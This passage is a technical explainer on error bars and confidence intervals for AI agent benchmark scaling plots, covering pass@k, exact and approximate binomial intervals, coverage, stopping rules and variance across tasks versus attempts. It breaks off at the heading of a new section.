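# Error bars and confidence intervals in scaling plots for AI agent evaluations

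## What a scaling plot for agents shows and what an error bar adds

An AI agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools (such as a command line or web browser) and runs its steps in sequence. Developers and government institutes test agents on benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks with a way of grading each one. In a typical task, the agent must repair a bug in a software project, and it passes if the project's tests then succeed. A scaling plot is a graph of success against effort, which may be measured in attempts, time, money or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). An error bar is a line or shaded band around a plotted value that shows how far chance may have shifted it.

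Chance matters because an agent rarely does the same thing twice. The model picks its words partly at random. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, an overview from a 2026 machine-learning conference, names hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure as other causes. Small differences then grow over a long task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that repeated runs of the same coding agent often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then pursue different solutions.

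### One table, three curves

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at each of four tasks. An attempt is one complete run on one task, which other authors call a "trial", "run" or "trajectory". The results below are invented. The number after each pass is how many thousand tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. Each attempt could use up to 5 million tokens.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Pass rate |
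|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass (40) | pass (60) | pass (50) | pass (90) | pass (70) | 100% |
| B | pass (300) | fail | pass (800) | pass (400) | fail | 60% |
| C | fail | fail | pass (3,000) | fail | fail | 20% |
| D | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0% |
| All tasks | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 45% |

Nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, so the observed pass rate is 45%. This estimates the true pass rate, the fraction of attempts that would succeed if the agent repeated the task indefinitely.

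One common plot shows pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The value at k = 2 is the share of pairs of attempts that contain at least one pass, averaged over the tasks. Of the ten possible pairs for each task, all ten contain a pass for task A, nine for B, four for C and none for D, so the average is 57.5%. The same method gives 65% for three attempts and 75% for five.

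Another plot shows pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. It drops from 45% at k = 1 to 32.5% at k = 2, because both attempts succeed in only three of the ten pairs for task B and in none for task C. By k = 5 it is 25%, because task A is the only one the agent passes every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents whose users expect the same result every time.

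The same guide describes pass@k as approaching 100% and pass^k as falling to 0% by the tenth attempt, which is about right for a single task of middling difficulty. Averages over a benchmark tend to level off earlier, because a benchmark usually contains some tasks the agent always passes and some it always fails. A single task with a 45% pass rate would reach a pass@k of about 95% after five attempts, compared with 75% for the table above. The pass@k and pass^k curves can still be far apart on a real benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding model called DeepSWE-preview ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With one of their two scaffolds, it scored 34.4% at k = 1. At k = 5, its pass@k was 52.9% and its pass^k was 15.5%.

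The remaining plot puts tokens on the horizontal axis, usually on a scale where each step multiplies the budget by ten. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) build it in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by scoring each attempt as zero until the token at which it first succeeds and as one from then on, then averaging over attempts. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget. In the invented table, 25% of attempts have succeeded by 100,000 tokens, 35% by 500,000, 40% by a million and 45% by 5 million. The curve ends at 45%, the ordinary pass rate at the full budget. This differs from the 75% that five attempts reach, because the curve shows the effect of longer attempts rather than more of them.

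Evaluators now ask for such curves because a single score depends on where they happened to stop the agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *More compute, more capability* that the score is only a lower bound if the curve is still rising at that point. The effect of the stopping point varies a lot. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average across six models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens increased scores by 0.3 points.

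### Standard errors, intervals and "95%"

Each column of the table is one complete run of the benchmark. An evaluator who ran it only once could have reported 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on luck. The standard deviation of the five scores, roughly their typical distance from the average, is about 21 percentage points.

The standard error, by contrast, is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole experiment many times. Here the estimate is the average of five runs, which varies less than a single run does, and its standard error is about 9 points. More runs would leave the standard deviation between runs about the same but shrink the standard error, which halves when the number of runs quadruples.

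Graphs often don't make clear whether their error bars show the spread of the data or the uncertainty of an estimate. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that some readers mistake bars of one standard error for the spread of the data. It adds that the confidence level of such bars depends on the sample size, and is about 68% with large samples but 58% with three observations. There is also no standard convention for what the bars should show. McFadyen and colleagues shade one standard error across models in one graph, and in another they draw bars from the 25th to the 75th percentile of tokens used. They explain the choice in both captions, and readers need at least that much.

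A confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. A common approximation extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives 27% to 63%. Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value. Suppose the true pass rate is 45% and a hundred teams each repeat the experiment and compute a 95% interval. If the procedure has its stated coverage, about 95 of those intervals will include 45%, and the teams whose intervals miss it will have no way of knowing. Some procedures fall short of their stated coverage, especially with few attempts, but an exact interval guarantees at least that coverage at any sample size if its assumptions hold.

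The 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true pass rate, over many repetitions. It is not the probability that the true pass rate lies between 27% and 63%, because the true rate is a fixed number that this particular interval either contains or does not. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list this mistake among the standard misinterpretations. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces it to confusing what is known before the data arrive with what is known afterwards. Calculating a probability for this particular interval requires a further assumption about which pass rates were plausible before seeing the data.

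When two equally precise studies measure the same quantity, the 95% confidence interval from the first has an 83% chance of containing the estimate from the second, according to Greenland and colleagues. Expecting 95% is a related mistake, because it ignores the error in the second estimate.

Experienced researchers make these mistakes too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. Statisticians disagree about which everyday wording is acceptable, and some would rename the confidence interval a "compatibility interval". That name suggests a workable reading, in which the interval contains the values of the true pass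 rate that are reasonably compatible with the observed results, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

### The same tasks again, or new ones

One of those assumptions is about what would count as repeating the experiment. The agent could try the same four tasks again, or it could face four new tasks of the same kind. An error bar can represent the variation across either kind of repetition, and the two error bars may be very different.

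For the first question, the spread between columns matters. All five columns contain the same tasks, so they differ only through rerun noise, the variation in a score when the same agent repeats the same tasks. The standard error of 9 points came from this spread. For the second question, the spread between rows matters. The four tasks have pass rates of 100%, 60%, 20% and 0%, and another draw of four might have included two like A and none like D. If the tasks count as a sample from a larger pool, the same calculation applied to their pass rates gives a standard error of about 22 points and a rough interval from almost 0% to nearly 90%, although four tasks are too few for the two-standard-error recipe. The larger standard error includes both rerun noise and task-sampling uncertainty, which arises because a benchmark holds only some of the tasks one cares about.

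*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each would give the same answers on every rerun. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. The second model is better on those 100 questions, and no error bar is needed to say so. But on 100 new questions, a model's number of correct answers would typically shift by about five, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better on questions in general.

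*New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets benchmark accuracy, for the fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy, for the broader population of similar items. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the uncertainty from selecting the items. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when it is unclear which would do better on similar questions.

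The right target depends on the claim. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator and asks only that the evaluator state it. Wang argues that rerun noise alone is enough when the specific items are the point, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a famous open problem, but that most benchmarks exist to measure an underlying ability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise assumes that the questions are a random draw from a larger, unseen population. This seems the better default for agents, because users want a coding agent to fix bugs beyond the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, which the projects' maintainers repaired long ago. The narrower question of how an agent performs on those specific items is still useful, for instance when a developer wants to know whether a change to the scaffold broke something that used to work.

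The distinction also matters when deciding how to spend an evaluation budget. More attempts per task reduce rerun noise, but only more tasks reduce task-sampling uncertainty. The FrontierMath results of McFadyen and colleagues are based on ten attempts per task, or 120 attempts per model, but only 12 tasks. They also include The Last Ones, a simulated computer network that agents try to break into, as a single task. Repeated attempts at this task can show how reliably an agent gets through that network, but no number of attempts can support a confidence interval for its performance on networks in general.

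### What no error bar covers

Calculating either kind of interval assumes that the pass and fail marks are correct. The five failures on Task D in the table could mean either that the task is too hard for the agent or that the task's grader rejects every correct answer. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of its many attempts at a task, a broken task is a more likely explanation than an incapable agent.

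Faulty tasks are common even in prominent benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated screen flagged suspicious tasks, and five software engineers then reviewed each one. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so working solutions failed. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, above the roughly 70% that would be possible if no broken task could be passed, so the lenient tests evidently matter too. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

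Leaked tasks are another source of error that repeated runs cannot expose. OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, whose public problems and solutions had entered training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models from three companies could each reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Leakage can even narrow an error bar, because an agent that has memorized the fix will tend to pass on every attempt.

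A confidence interval for performance on new tasks assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample, but hardly any benchmark is built that way. SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 open-source Python projects, so its error bars apply, at best, to other bugs from similar projects. A company with a large private codebase in another language has to judge how well the results carry over to its own code. Adding another thousand bugs from the same 12 projects would make the error bars much shorter but would not make that judgement easier.

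## Exact intervals for a single pass rate

The simplest point on a scaling plot is the pass rate of one agent on one task. Suppose the agent makes n attempts and c of them succeed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same true pass rate p, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly c successes is then

(n choose c) × pᶜ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ

where "n choose c" is the number of ways to pick which c of the n attempts succeed. This formula holds for any number of attempts, so an interval based on it doesn't need n to be large.

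### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The standard exact interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, contains every pass rate that the observed result does not rule out. For example, an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts. If its true pass rate were 40%, it would succeed at least 7 times in 5.5% of such runs. At 30%, it would do so in 1.1% of them. The lower limit is 34.8%, the pass rate at which the probability of at least 7 successes is 2.5%.

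The upper limit is the true rate at which an agent would get 7 or fewer successes 2.5% of the time. That probability is 7.0% at a true rate of 90% and 1.2% at 95%. It is 2.5% at 93.3%, so the 95% interval runs from 34.8% to 93.3%.

Statisticians call this inverting a pair of tests, because each candidate rate undergoes one test for being too low and another for being too high, and the interval keeps the rates that survive both. In symbols, the limits L and U solve

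P(at least c successes, if p = L) = 0.025
P(at most c successes, if p = U) = 0.025

except that L is 0 when c = 0 and U is 1 when c = n. The interval misses the true rate only when one of the two tests rejects it. Each test does that at most 2.5% of the time, so the coverage is at least 95% for every p and every n.

There is a shortcut for solving the equations. Imagine that each attempt draws a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeds if the number is below p. At least c attempts succeed exactly when the c-th smallest of the n numbers is below p, and that number follows a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. L is therefore the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution with parameters c and n − c + 1. By the same reasoning, U is the 97.5% quantile of the one with parameters c + 1 and n − c. In Python, after importing `beta` from `scipy.stats`, one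 line gives both:

`beta.ppf([0.025, 0.975], [c, c + 1], [n - c + 1, n - c])`

The line returns no number for the lower limit when c = 0 or for the upper limit when c = n. The user should set these limits to 0 and 1, respectively.

### Why the exact interval is wider than necessary

Ten attempts can produce only eleven results, so there are only eleven possible intervals. An agent whose true rate is 90% gets 6 or fewer successes 1.3% of the time and 7 or fewer 7.0% of the time. Coverage is 98.7% if the interval for 7 of 10 includes 90%, as the Clopper-Pearson interval does, and 93.0% if it doesn't. Neither choice gives exactly 95%, so a method that guarantees at least 95% coverage has to include 90% in that interval.

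The split into two tails adds further width. The method allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, but an agent with a true rate of 90% gets a perfect score on ten attempts 35% of the time, so no result is surprisingly high and the 2.5% on that side goes unused. Other exact intervals can divide the 5% unevenly and are shorter, but they have odd properties. For example, Thulin (2013) notes in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the shortest of them can produce a 90% interval that is not contained in the 95% interval from the same data.

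### Three approximate intervals

Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval instead. With p̂ = c/n for the observed pass rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval is the observed pass rate p̂ plus or minus two standard errors. It treats p̂ as normally distributed and estimates the standard error as if p̂ were the true rate. The second approximation causes most of the interval's inaccuracy, because a lucky run of passes lowers both the apparent failure rate and the estimated standard error.

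The Wilson interval, also called the score interval, keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate rate, as the Clopper-Pearson tests do. The solution is

(c + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

The centre of the Wilson interval lies between the observed rate and 50%. At 95% confidence, z² is close to 4, so the centre is nearly the pass rate after adding two successes and two failures. *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) proposes making that addition and then using the Wald formula. For 7 successes in 10, the adjusted data are 9 in 14, which gives an interval of 39% to 89%.

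The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability distribution for p and updates it with the data. The starting distribution is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, a conventional choice when little is known in advance. The interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the updated distribution, which is a beta distribution with parameters c + ½ and n − c + ½. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, set the lower limit to 0 when c = 0 and the upper limit to 1 when c = n. The table does the same.

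| 95% interval | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 34.8% to 93.3% | 0% to 30.8% | 47.8% to 100% |
| Wilson | 39.7% to 89.2% | 0% to 27.8% | 56.6% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 39.4% to 90.7% | 0% to 21.7% | 62.1% to 100% |
| Wald | 41.6% to 98.4% | 0% to 0% | 100% to 100% |

For 7 of 10, all four intervals are so wide that the choice between them hardly changes the conclusion. For the other two results, the choice matters a great deal. The Wald interval for 5 of 5 has zero width, which wrongly implies that five successes prove the agent never fails. The Wald interval can also extend past 100%. For 9 of 10, it runs from 71% to 109%.

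### Zero and perfect scores

With no successes in n attempts, the Clopper-Pearson equation for the upper limit U reduces to (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.025, so U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n). If all n attempts succeed, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n).

Often an evaluator needs only one limit, such as an upper limit on how often an agent might delete a user's files. A one-sided 95% limit puts the whole 5% allowance for error on that side, so 0.05 replaces 0.025. After ten attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 25.9%, compared with 30.8% for the two-sided interval. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses one-sided Clopper-Pearson limits in a test of whether an agent's changes to itself improve its pass/fail results.

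The rule of three approximates the one-sided limit. After n attempts with no failures, it puts the failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 attempts the rule gives 3%, and the exact limit is 2.95%. The rule is less accurate for small n. At seven attempts it is about 8 percentage points too high, according to the documentation of *evalpower*, a Python package for analysing repeated agent runs. The package uses the exact formula, which gives a limit of 17.1% after 16 runs with no failures.

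Solving the formula for the number of attempts shows how many a reliability claim requires. Supporting a pass rate above 90% with 95% confidence requires 29 successes in a row, and supporting one above 99% requires 299.

The evaluator should choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before seeing the results. Suppose someone plans a two-sided 95% interval for ten attempts but switches to the one-sided limit whenever no attempt succeeds. If the true pass rate is 26%, the coverage of this mixed procedure is 92.7%, below the nominal 95%.

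### Calculating coverage

For a given n and p, the coverage for a single pass rate is the sum of the probabilities of the possible results whose intervals contain p. This can be calculated without simulation.

With ten attempts and a true pass rate of 90%, the Wald interval contains the true rate when there are 6, 7, 8 or 9 successes. These results have probabilities of 1.1%, 5.7%, 19.4% and 38.7%, so the interval's coverage is 65%. Most of the misses come from perfect scores, which occur 35% of the time and produce an interval containing only 100%. The same calculation gives 98.7% coverage for the Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals. The Wilson interval's coverage is 93.0% because its upper limit for 7 successes is 89.2%, just below the true rate.

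Brown and colleagues made this calculation for a wide range of cases and found that more data does not reliably fix the Wald interval's poor coverage. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 attempts, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. With 100 attempts, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%.

In their most extreme example, the true rate is 0.5%. Coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 attempts, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop again happens because the number of successes must be a whole number. At 591 attempts, the interval for a single success just reaches 0.5%. At 592, it ends just below 0.5%, so coverage loses the roughly 15% of cases with exactly one success. An evaluator measuring a rare failure could easily be in this range.

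Textbooks usually warn against the Wald interval for small samples, often by requiring that both np and n(1 − p) be at least 5. Brown and colleagues showed that under this rule the coverage can still drop to 87.5% or lower, even as n grows without limit. Raising the threshold to 10 improves that figure only to 92.6%. The evaluator also can't check the rule, because it depends on the unknown p. Using p̂ instead does not help, since p̂ comes from the same sample as the interval and an unlucky sample can distort both.

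The same problem affects evaluations of language models more broadly. The bell-curve approximation rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which concerns averages of many observations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that methods based on the CLT usually make error bars far too small on small benchmarks.

### Guaranteed or average coverage

Nobody in this literature defends the Wald interval. The dispute is about whether "95%" should be a minimum or an average.

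Agresti and Coull argued for the average. A researcher uses intervals on many problems with different true rates, and in their view most practitioners take 95% to mean how often the method is right over all of them. They averaged the coverage over every true rate from 0 to 100%, giving each the same weight:

| Attempts | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0% | 95.5% | 64.1% |
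| 15 | 98.0% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| 30 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 96.5% | 95.1% | 92.2% |

By this measure, the exact interval is less accurate than the Wilson approximation. However, the Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply at some true rates near 0 and 100%. With ten attempts, it falls to 83.5% when the true rate is 1.8% or 98.2%. With more attempts, these dips remain but move closer to 0 and 100%. Agresti and Coull considered them tolerable because they are narrow. With ten attempts, coverage is below 90% for only 1.9% of possible true rates.

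Brown and colleagues agreed, calling the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommending Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 attempts. Several statisticians objected in comments published with the paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that if exactly 95% is unattainable, too much coverage is better than too little, and that it makes the intervals only slightly longer. They calculated that with 25 attempts, two of the shorter exact intervals are at most 2.5 percentage points longer on average than the Jeffreys interval. Brown and colleagues replied that the difference can be 8% to 10% of the interval's length, which they did not consider negligible. They added that most statistical models are only approximately true, so the data cannot support a strict guarantee of coverage.

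Thulin later calculated how much length the Clopper-Pearson interval adds to guarantee its coverage. It is longer than the approximate intervals by about 1/n on average, where n is the number of attempts, or roughly 10 percentage points for ten attempts and 1 point for a hundred. This extra length barely depends on the true rate. A Jeffreys interval 5 points long requires roughly 290 attempts if the pass rate is 5% and 1,500 if it is 50%, and a Clopper-Pearson interval of the same length requires about 40 more in either case. The approximate intervals, however, can fall below their nominal coverage. With 250 attempts and true rates between 1% and 99%, the minimum coverage is about 88% for Jeffreys and 93% for Wilson.

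Coverage is worst when the true rate is near 0 or 100%, and these rates matter for agents even though defenders of average coverage regard them as uninteresting. Many agents either nearly always pass a given task or nearly always fail it. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Two of the models had either zero or eight full passes on more than half of the tasks, and the other two did so on six tasks each. Many safety evaluations also set out to measure high reliability and rare failures.

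The Jeffreys interval can also make an agent look too reliable. After no failures in ten attempts, it puts the failure rate below 21.7%, but an agent that fails 22% of the time would have no failures in about 8% of such experiments. Brown and colleagues offer a modified version that uses the exact limit in this case.

The Clopper-Pearson interval therefore seems the better default for a single task, especially when the claim is that an agent is reliable or safe. The Wilson interval is a reasonable choice for middling rates, or when an evaluator wants typical coverage near 95%, but replacing Clopper-Pearson with Wilson loses the guarantee. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking that a change has not made an agent worse, passes an agent only if the lower limit reaches a required pass rate. The proof that it rarely passes a bad agent uses Clopper-Pearson, but in practice the method uses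 Wilson, on the grounds that the coverage is similar. For ten successes in ten attempts, the Wilson lower limit is 72.2%. An agent with that true rate would get a perfect score 3.9% of the time, which exceeds the exact method's one-sided limit of 2.5%.

### When attempts are not independent

An exact interval is exact only if the attempts are independent, the success probability is constant and the number of attempts was fixed in advance. Agent evaluations can violate any of these conditions.

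A shared cache is the simplest violation of independence. If the system stores the model's first response and returns it for the next nine attempts, ten successes provide only as much information as one. The formula gives 69% to 100% for ten out of ten, but the correct interval is 2.5% to 100%, the same as for a single success. Partial dependence is harder to notice. If any two of ten attempts have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they ran on the same overloaded server, the observed pass rate varies as much as it would with three or four independent attempts. This can't be detected from one batch of results, because all the attempts in it share the same conditions. Clearing caches and resetting the environment before each attempt removes the most obvious causes, and spreading attempts over different days and machines helps with the rest.

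Attempts can differ as long as the differences are drawn afresh each time. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies trained by trial and error, starts each episode from an independently sampled state and draws new random disturbances. The success probability is then an average over starting states, and the binomial formula holds. For agents, *Bank-World* requires attempts to be independent and identically distributed for a given task and a fixed configuration. If the developer updates the model after five of the ten attempts, the results come from two different agents.

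An agent that remembers earlier attempts has no single pass rate to estimate, because it is likely to do better on its second attempt after reading the error message from its first failure. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of models that write computer-checked proofs, estimates success from the number of passes when attempts are independent. When feedback carries over, it measures the share of sequences that succeed within a given number of attempts. The second method is the right one for any agent with memory. Ten fresh sequences of four linked attempts are then ten observations, so the Clopper-Pearson formula applies with n = 10, not 40.

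Some tests give the same result every time. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of a commercial AI pipeline, reproduces a Wilson interval of 64.6% to 100% for seven passes in seven tests. It does not treat the interval as evidence about safety in production, because the tests were hand-picked and rerunning them would give seven passes again.

### Stopping early

Many agent systems stop at the first success, because further attempts cost money and the user already has an answer. The number of attempts is then random and the number of successes is fixed at one.

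The pass rate calculated from a run that stops at the first success is biased upwards, because lucky runs end early and record a high rate. If the first success comes on attempt N, the obvious estimate is 1/N. Over many runs, this estimate averages 69% for an agent with a true rate of 50%, and 40% for one with a true rate of 20%.

The exact interval needs only a small change. The test for rates that are too low asks how often the first success would come by attempt N, and the test for rates that are too high asks how often it would take at least N attempts. Setting both probabilities to 2.5% gives

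L = 1 − 0.975^(1/N)
U = 1 − 0.025^(1/(N − 1))

with U = 1 if the first attempt succeeds. A first success on the fourth attempt gives 0.6% to 70.8%. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 of 4 is 0.6% to 80.6%, which has the same lower limit and a higher upper limit than necessary. An evaluator who overlooks the stopping rule therefore keeps the guaranteed coverage but plots a biased point inside an interval that is too long. If the system gives up after K attempts without a success, the interval is the usual one for 0 of K.

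The method also works when sampling stops at the r-th success, with r chosen in advance. If that success comes on attempt N, L is the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution with parameters r and N − r + 1, and U is the 97.5% quantile of the beta distribution with parameters r and N − r. When r is at least 2, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate. Brown and colleagues report that the Wald interval's coverage is also too low under this kind of sampling.

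Stopping when the interval looks convincing does more damage. Suppose an evaluator recalculates the Clopper-Pearson interval after every attempt and stops as soon as it excludes 50%, or after 20 attempts at the latest. If the true rate is 50%, the final interval will exclude it 10.7% of the time, more than double the intended maximum. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of attempts beforehand. If early stopping would save a lot of money, the evaluator can use exact intervals that medical statisticians have developed for trials with several planned stages. Thomas Santner, another commentator on the 2001 paper, pointed to published programs that calculate them. These methods require the evaluator to write down the stopping rule before the first attempt.

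## Intervals for an average over many tasks

Most points on a scaling plot are averages over a whole benchmark. If an agent makes N attempts at each of M tasks, its benchmark score is the share of all MN attempts that succeed. For a claim about new tasks, these attempts are not MN independent pieces of evidence, because an agent that passes a task once will probably pass it again. Twenty passes on one task may come from a strong agent or an easy task. Attempts at other tasks help distinguish these explanations, but a twenty-first pass on the same task adds little.

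### Between-task and within-task variance

Suppose the tasks are independent draws from a large pool, and the agent's true pass rate on task i is pᵢ. Over the pool, these rates have mean μ, which the evaluator wants to estimate, and variance τ², which is large when the agent almost always passes some tasks and almost never passes others. The result of a single attempt at task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and σ² is the average of this variance over the pool.

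The observed pass rate on a task equals its true rate plus noise from having only N attempts. The noise has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N and averages zero whatever the true rate is, so the two variances add up to τ² + σ²/N. Averaging over M independent tasks divides this sum by M:

variance of the benchmark average = τ²/M + σ²/(MN)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. More tasks reduce both terms of the variance, but more attempts per task reduce only the second. The standard error therefore never falls below τ/√M, however often the agent repeats the same tasks.

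Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, illustrate this with simulated data. They drew true pass rates for 20 tasks evenly between 0 and 100% and simulated 20 attempts at each. The agent succeeded in 48.25% of the 400 attempts, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Within-task noise accounted for about 7% of the variance, so unlimited attempts at these 20 tasks would have lowered the standard error only to about 7.1 points.

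How much repeats help depends on the two variances. Miller gives an example in which pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so τ² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts reduce the variance of the average by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeats help less if the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails each task, because σ² is then small.

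Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to get steadier scores. On a true-or-false test with pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a model at temperature zero always gives its most likely answer, so pass rates below 50% become 0 and those above 50% become 100%. The within-task noise disappears, but the between-task variance τ² triples to 1/4. The standard error of a single run stays the same, and extra attempts can no longer reduce it.

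### Pooling all the attempts

The common mistake is to put the total number of successes into a formula for a single pass rate. For the simulated data of Milletarì and Kundu, this gives a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 7.3. The formula uses μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of one attempt at a randomly chosen task and equals τ² + σ². It divides both terms by MN, the total number of attempts, which is correct for σ², but τ² should be divided only by M, the number of tasks.

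| Calculation | Variance | Standard error, 20 tasks × 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on new tasks | τ²/M + σ²/(MN) | 7.3 points |
| All attempts pooled | (τ² + σ²)/(MN) | 2.5 points |
| Performance on the same 20 tasks | σ²/(MN) | 2.0 points |

The first two rows are identical when N = 1. If the agent attempts each independently drawn task once, each result is a pass with probability μ, independently of the others. The number of passes then follows a binomial distribution even though the tasks differ in difficulty, and the Clopper-Pearson interval on that number is exact.

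With repeated attempts, the pooled interval is too narrow for a claim about new tasks. For 193 successes in 400 attempts, the pooled Clopper-Pearson interval is about 43% to 53%, while an interval that accounts for the grouping of attempts by task is 33% to 64%. More attempts on the same tasks make the problem worse. With evenly spread pass rates and 20 tasks, the pooled 95% interval contains μ about 53% of the time at 20 attempts per task and about 26% at 100.

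The same pooled interval is too wide for an average over a fixed set of tasks, because differences between those tasks add no uncertainty. Suppose an agent always passes ten tasks and always fails ten others. After 20 attempts at each task, the Clopper-Pearson interval for all 400 attempts is 45% to 55%, but every rerun would score exactly 50%. For a claim about new tasks, the 400 attempts are equivalent to 10 passes in 20 tasks, so the interval should be 27% to 73%.

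The standard error for the fixed benchmark is √(Σ p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1)) / M, where p̂ is a task's observed pass rate and the sum runs over all tasks. This requires at least two attempts per task. For the invented agent with pass rates of 100%, 60%, 20% and 0% over five attempts each, it gives 7.9 points. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Bayesian method instead, with a separate prior for the outcomes on each task and closed formulas for the intervals. The method also handles graded scores, such as partial credit.

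### Intervals from task averages

For new tasks, the simplest valid approach is to reduce each task to one number, its observed pass rate, and forget how many attempts produced it. The t interval then takes three steps:

1. Compute the average of the M pass rates and their standard deviation s, with M − 1 as the divisor.
2. Divide s by √M to get the standard error.
3. Go t standard errors either side of the average, where t is the 97.5% quantile of the t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.09 for 20 tasks and 1.98 for 100.

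The standard error doesn't require separate estimates of τ² and σ², because the variance of the observed pass rates already reflects both. Miller recommends the same standard error but uses 1.96 as the multiplier, a choice that makes little difference with more than about 50 tasks.

The t interval is exact only if the task averages follow a bell curve, and pass rates can be far from one. With one attempt at each of 20 tasks, an agent whose true pass rate is 90% gets a perfect score 12% of the time, and the interval then has zero width, however large the t multiplier.

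The bootstrap uses resampling instead of the formula. It draws M tasks at random from the benchmark with replacement, so some tasks repeat and others are left out. It keeps all the attempts at each drawn task together, computes the average, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of those averages are the limits of the 95% interval. Resampling individual attempts instead would repeat the pooling mistake.

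Bootstrap intervals are usually too short on small benchmarks because they only resample the tasks the evaluator has. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares interval methods on simulated scores and on subsets of real benchmark results. Bootstrap methods were overconfident in almost every case, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. For 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail results and, for continuous scores, a t interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps the limits between 0 and 100%. These recommendations come from simulations with a single run per item. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average but useful for complicated estimators or sampling schemes.

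### Tasks that share a source

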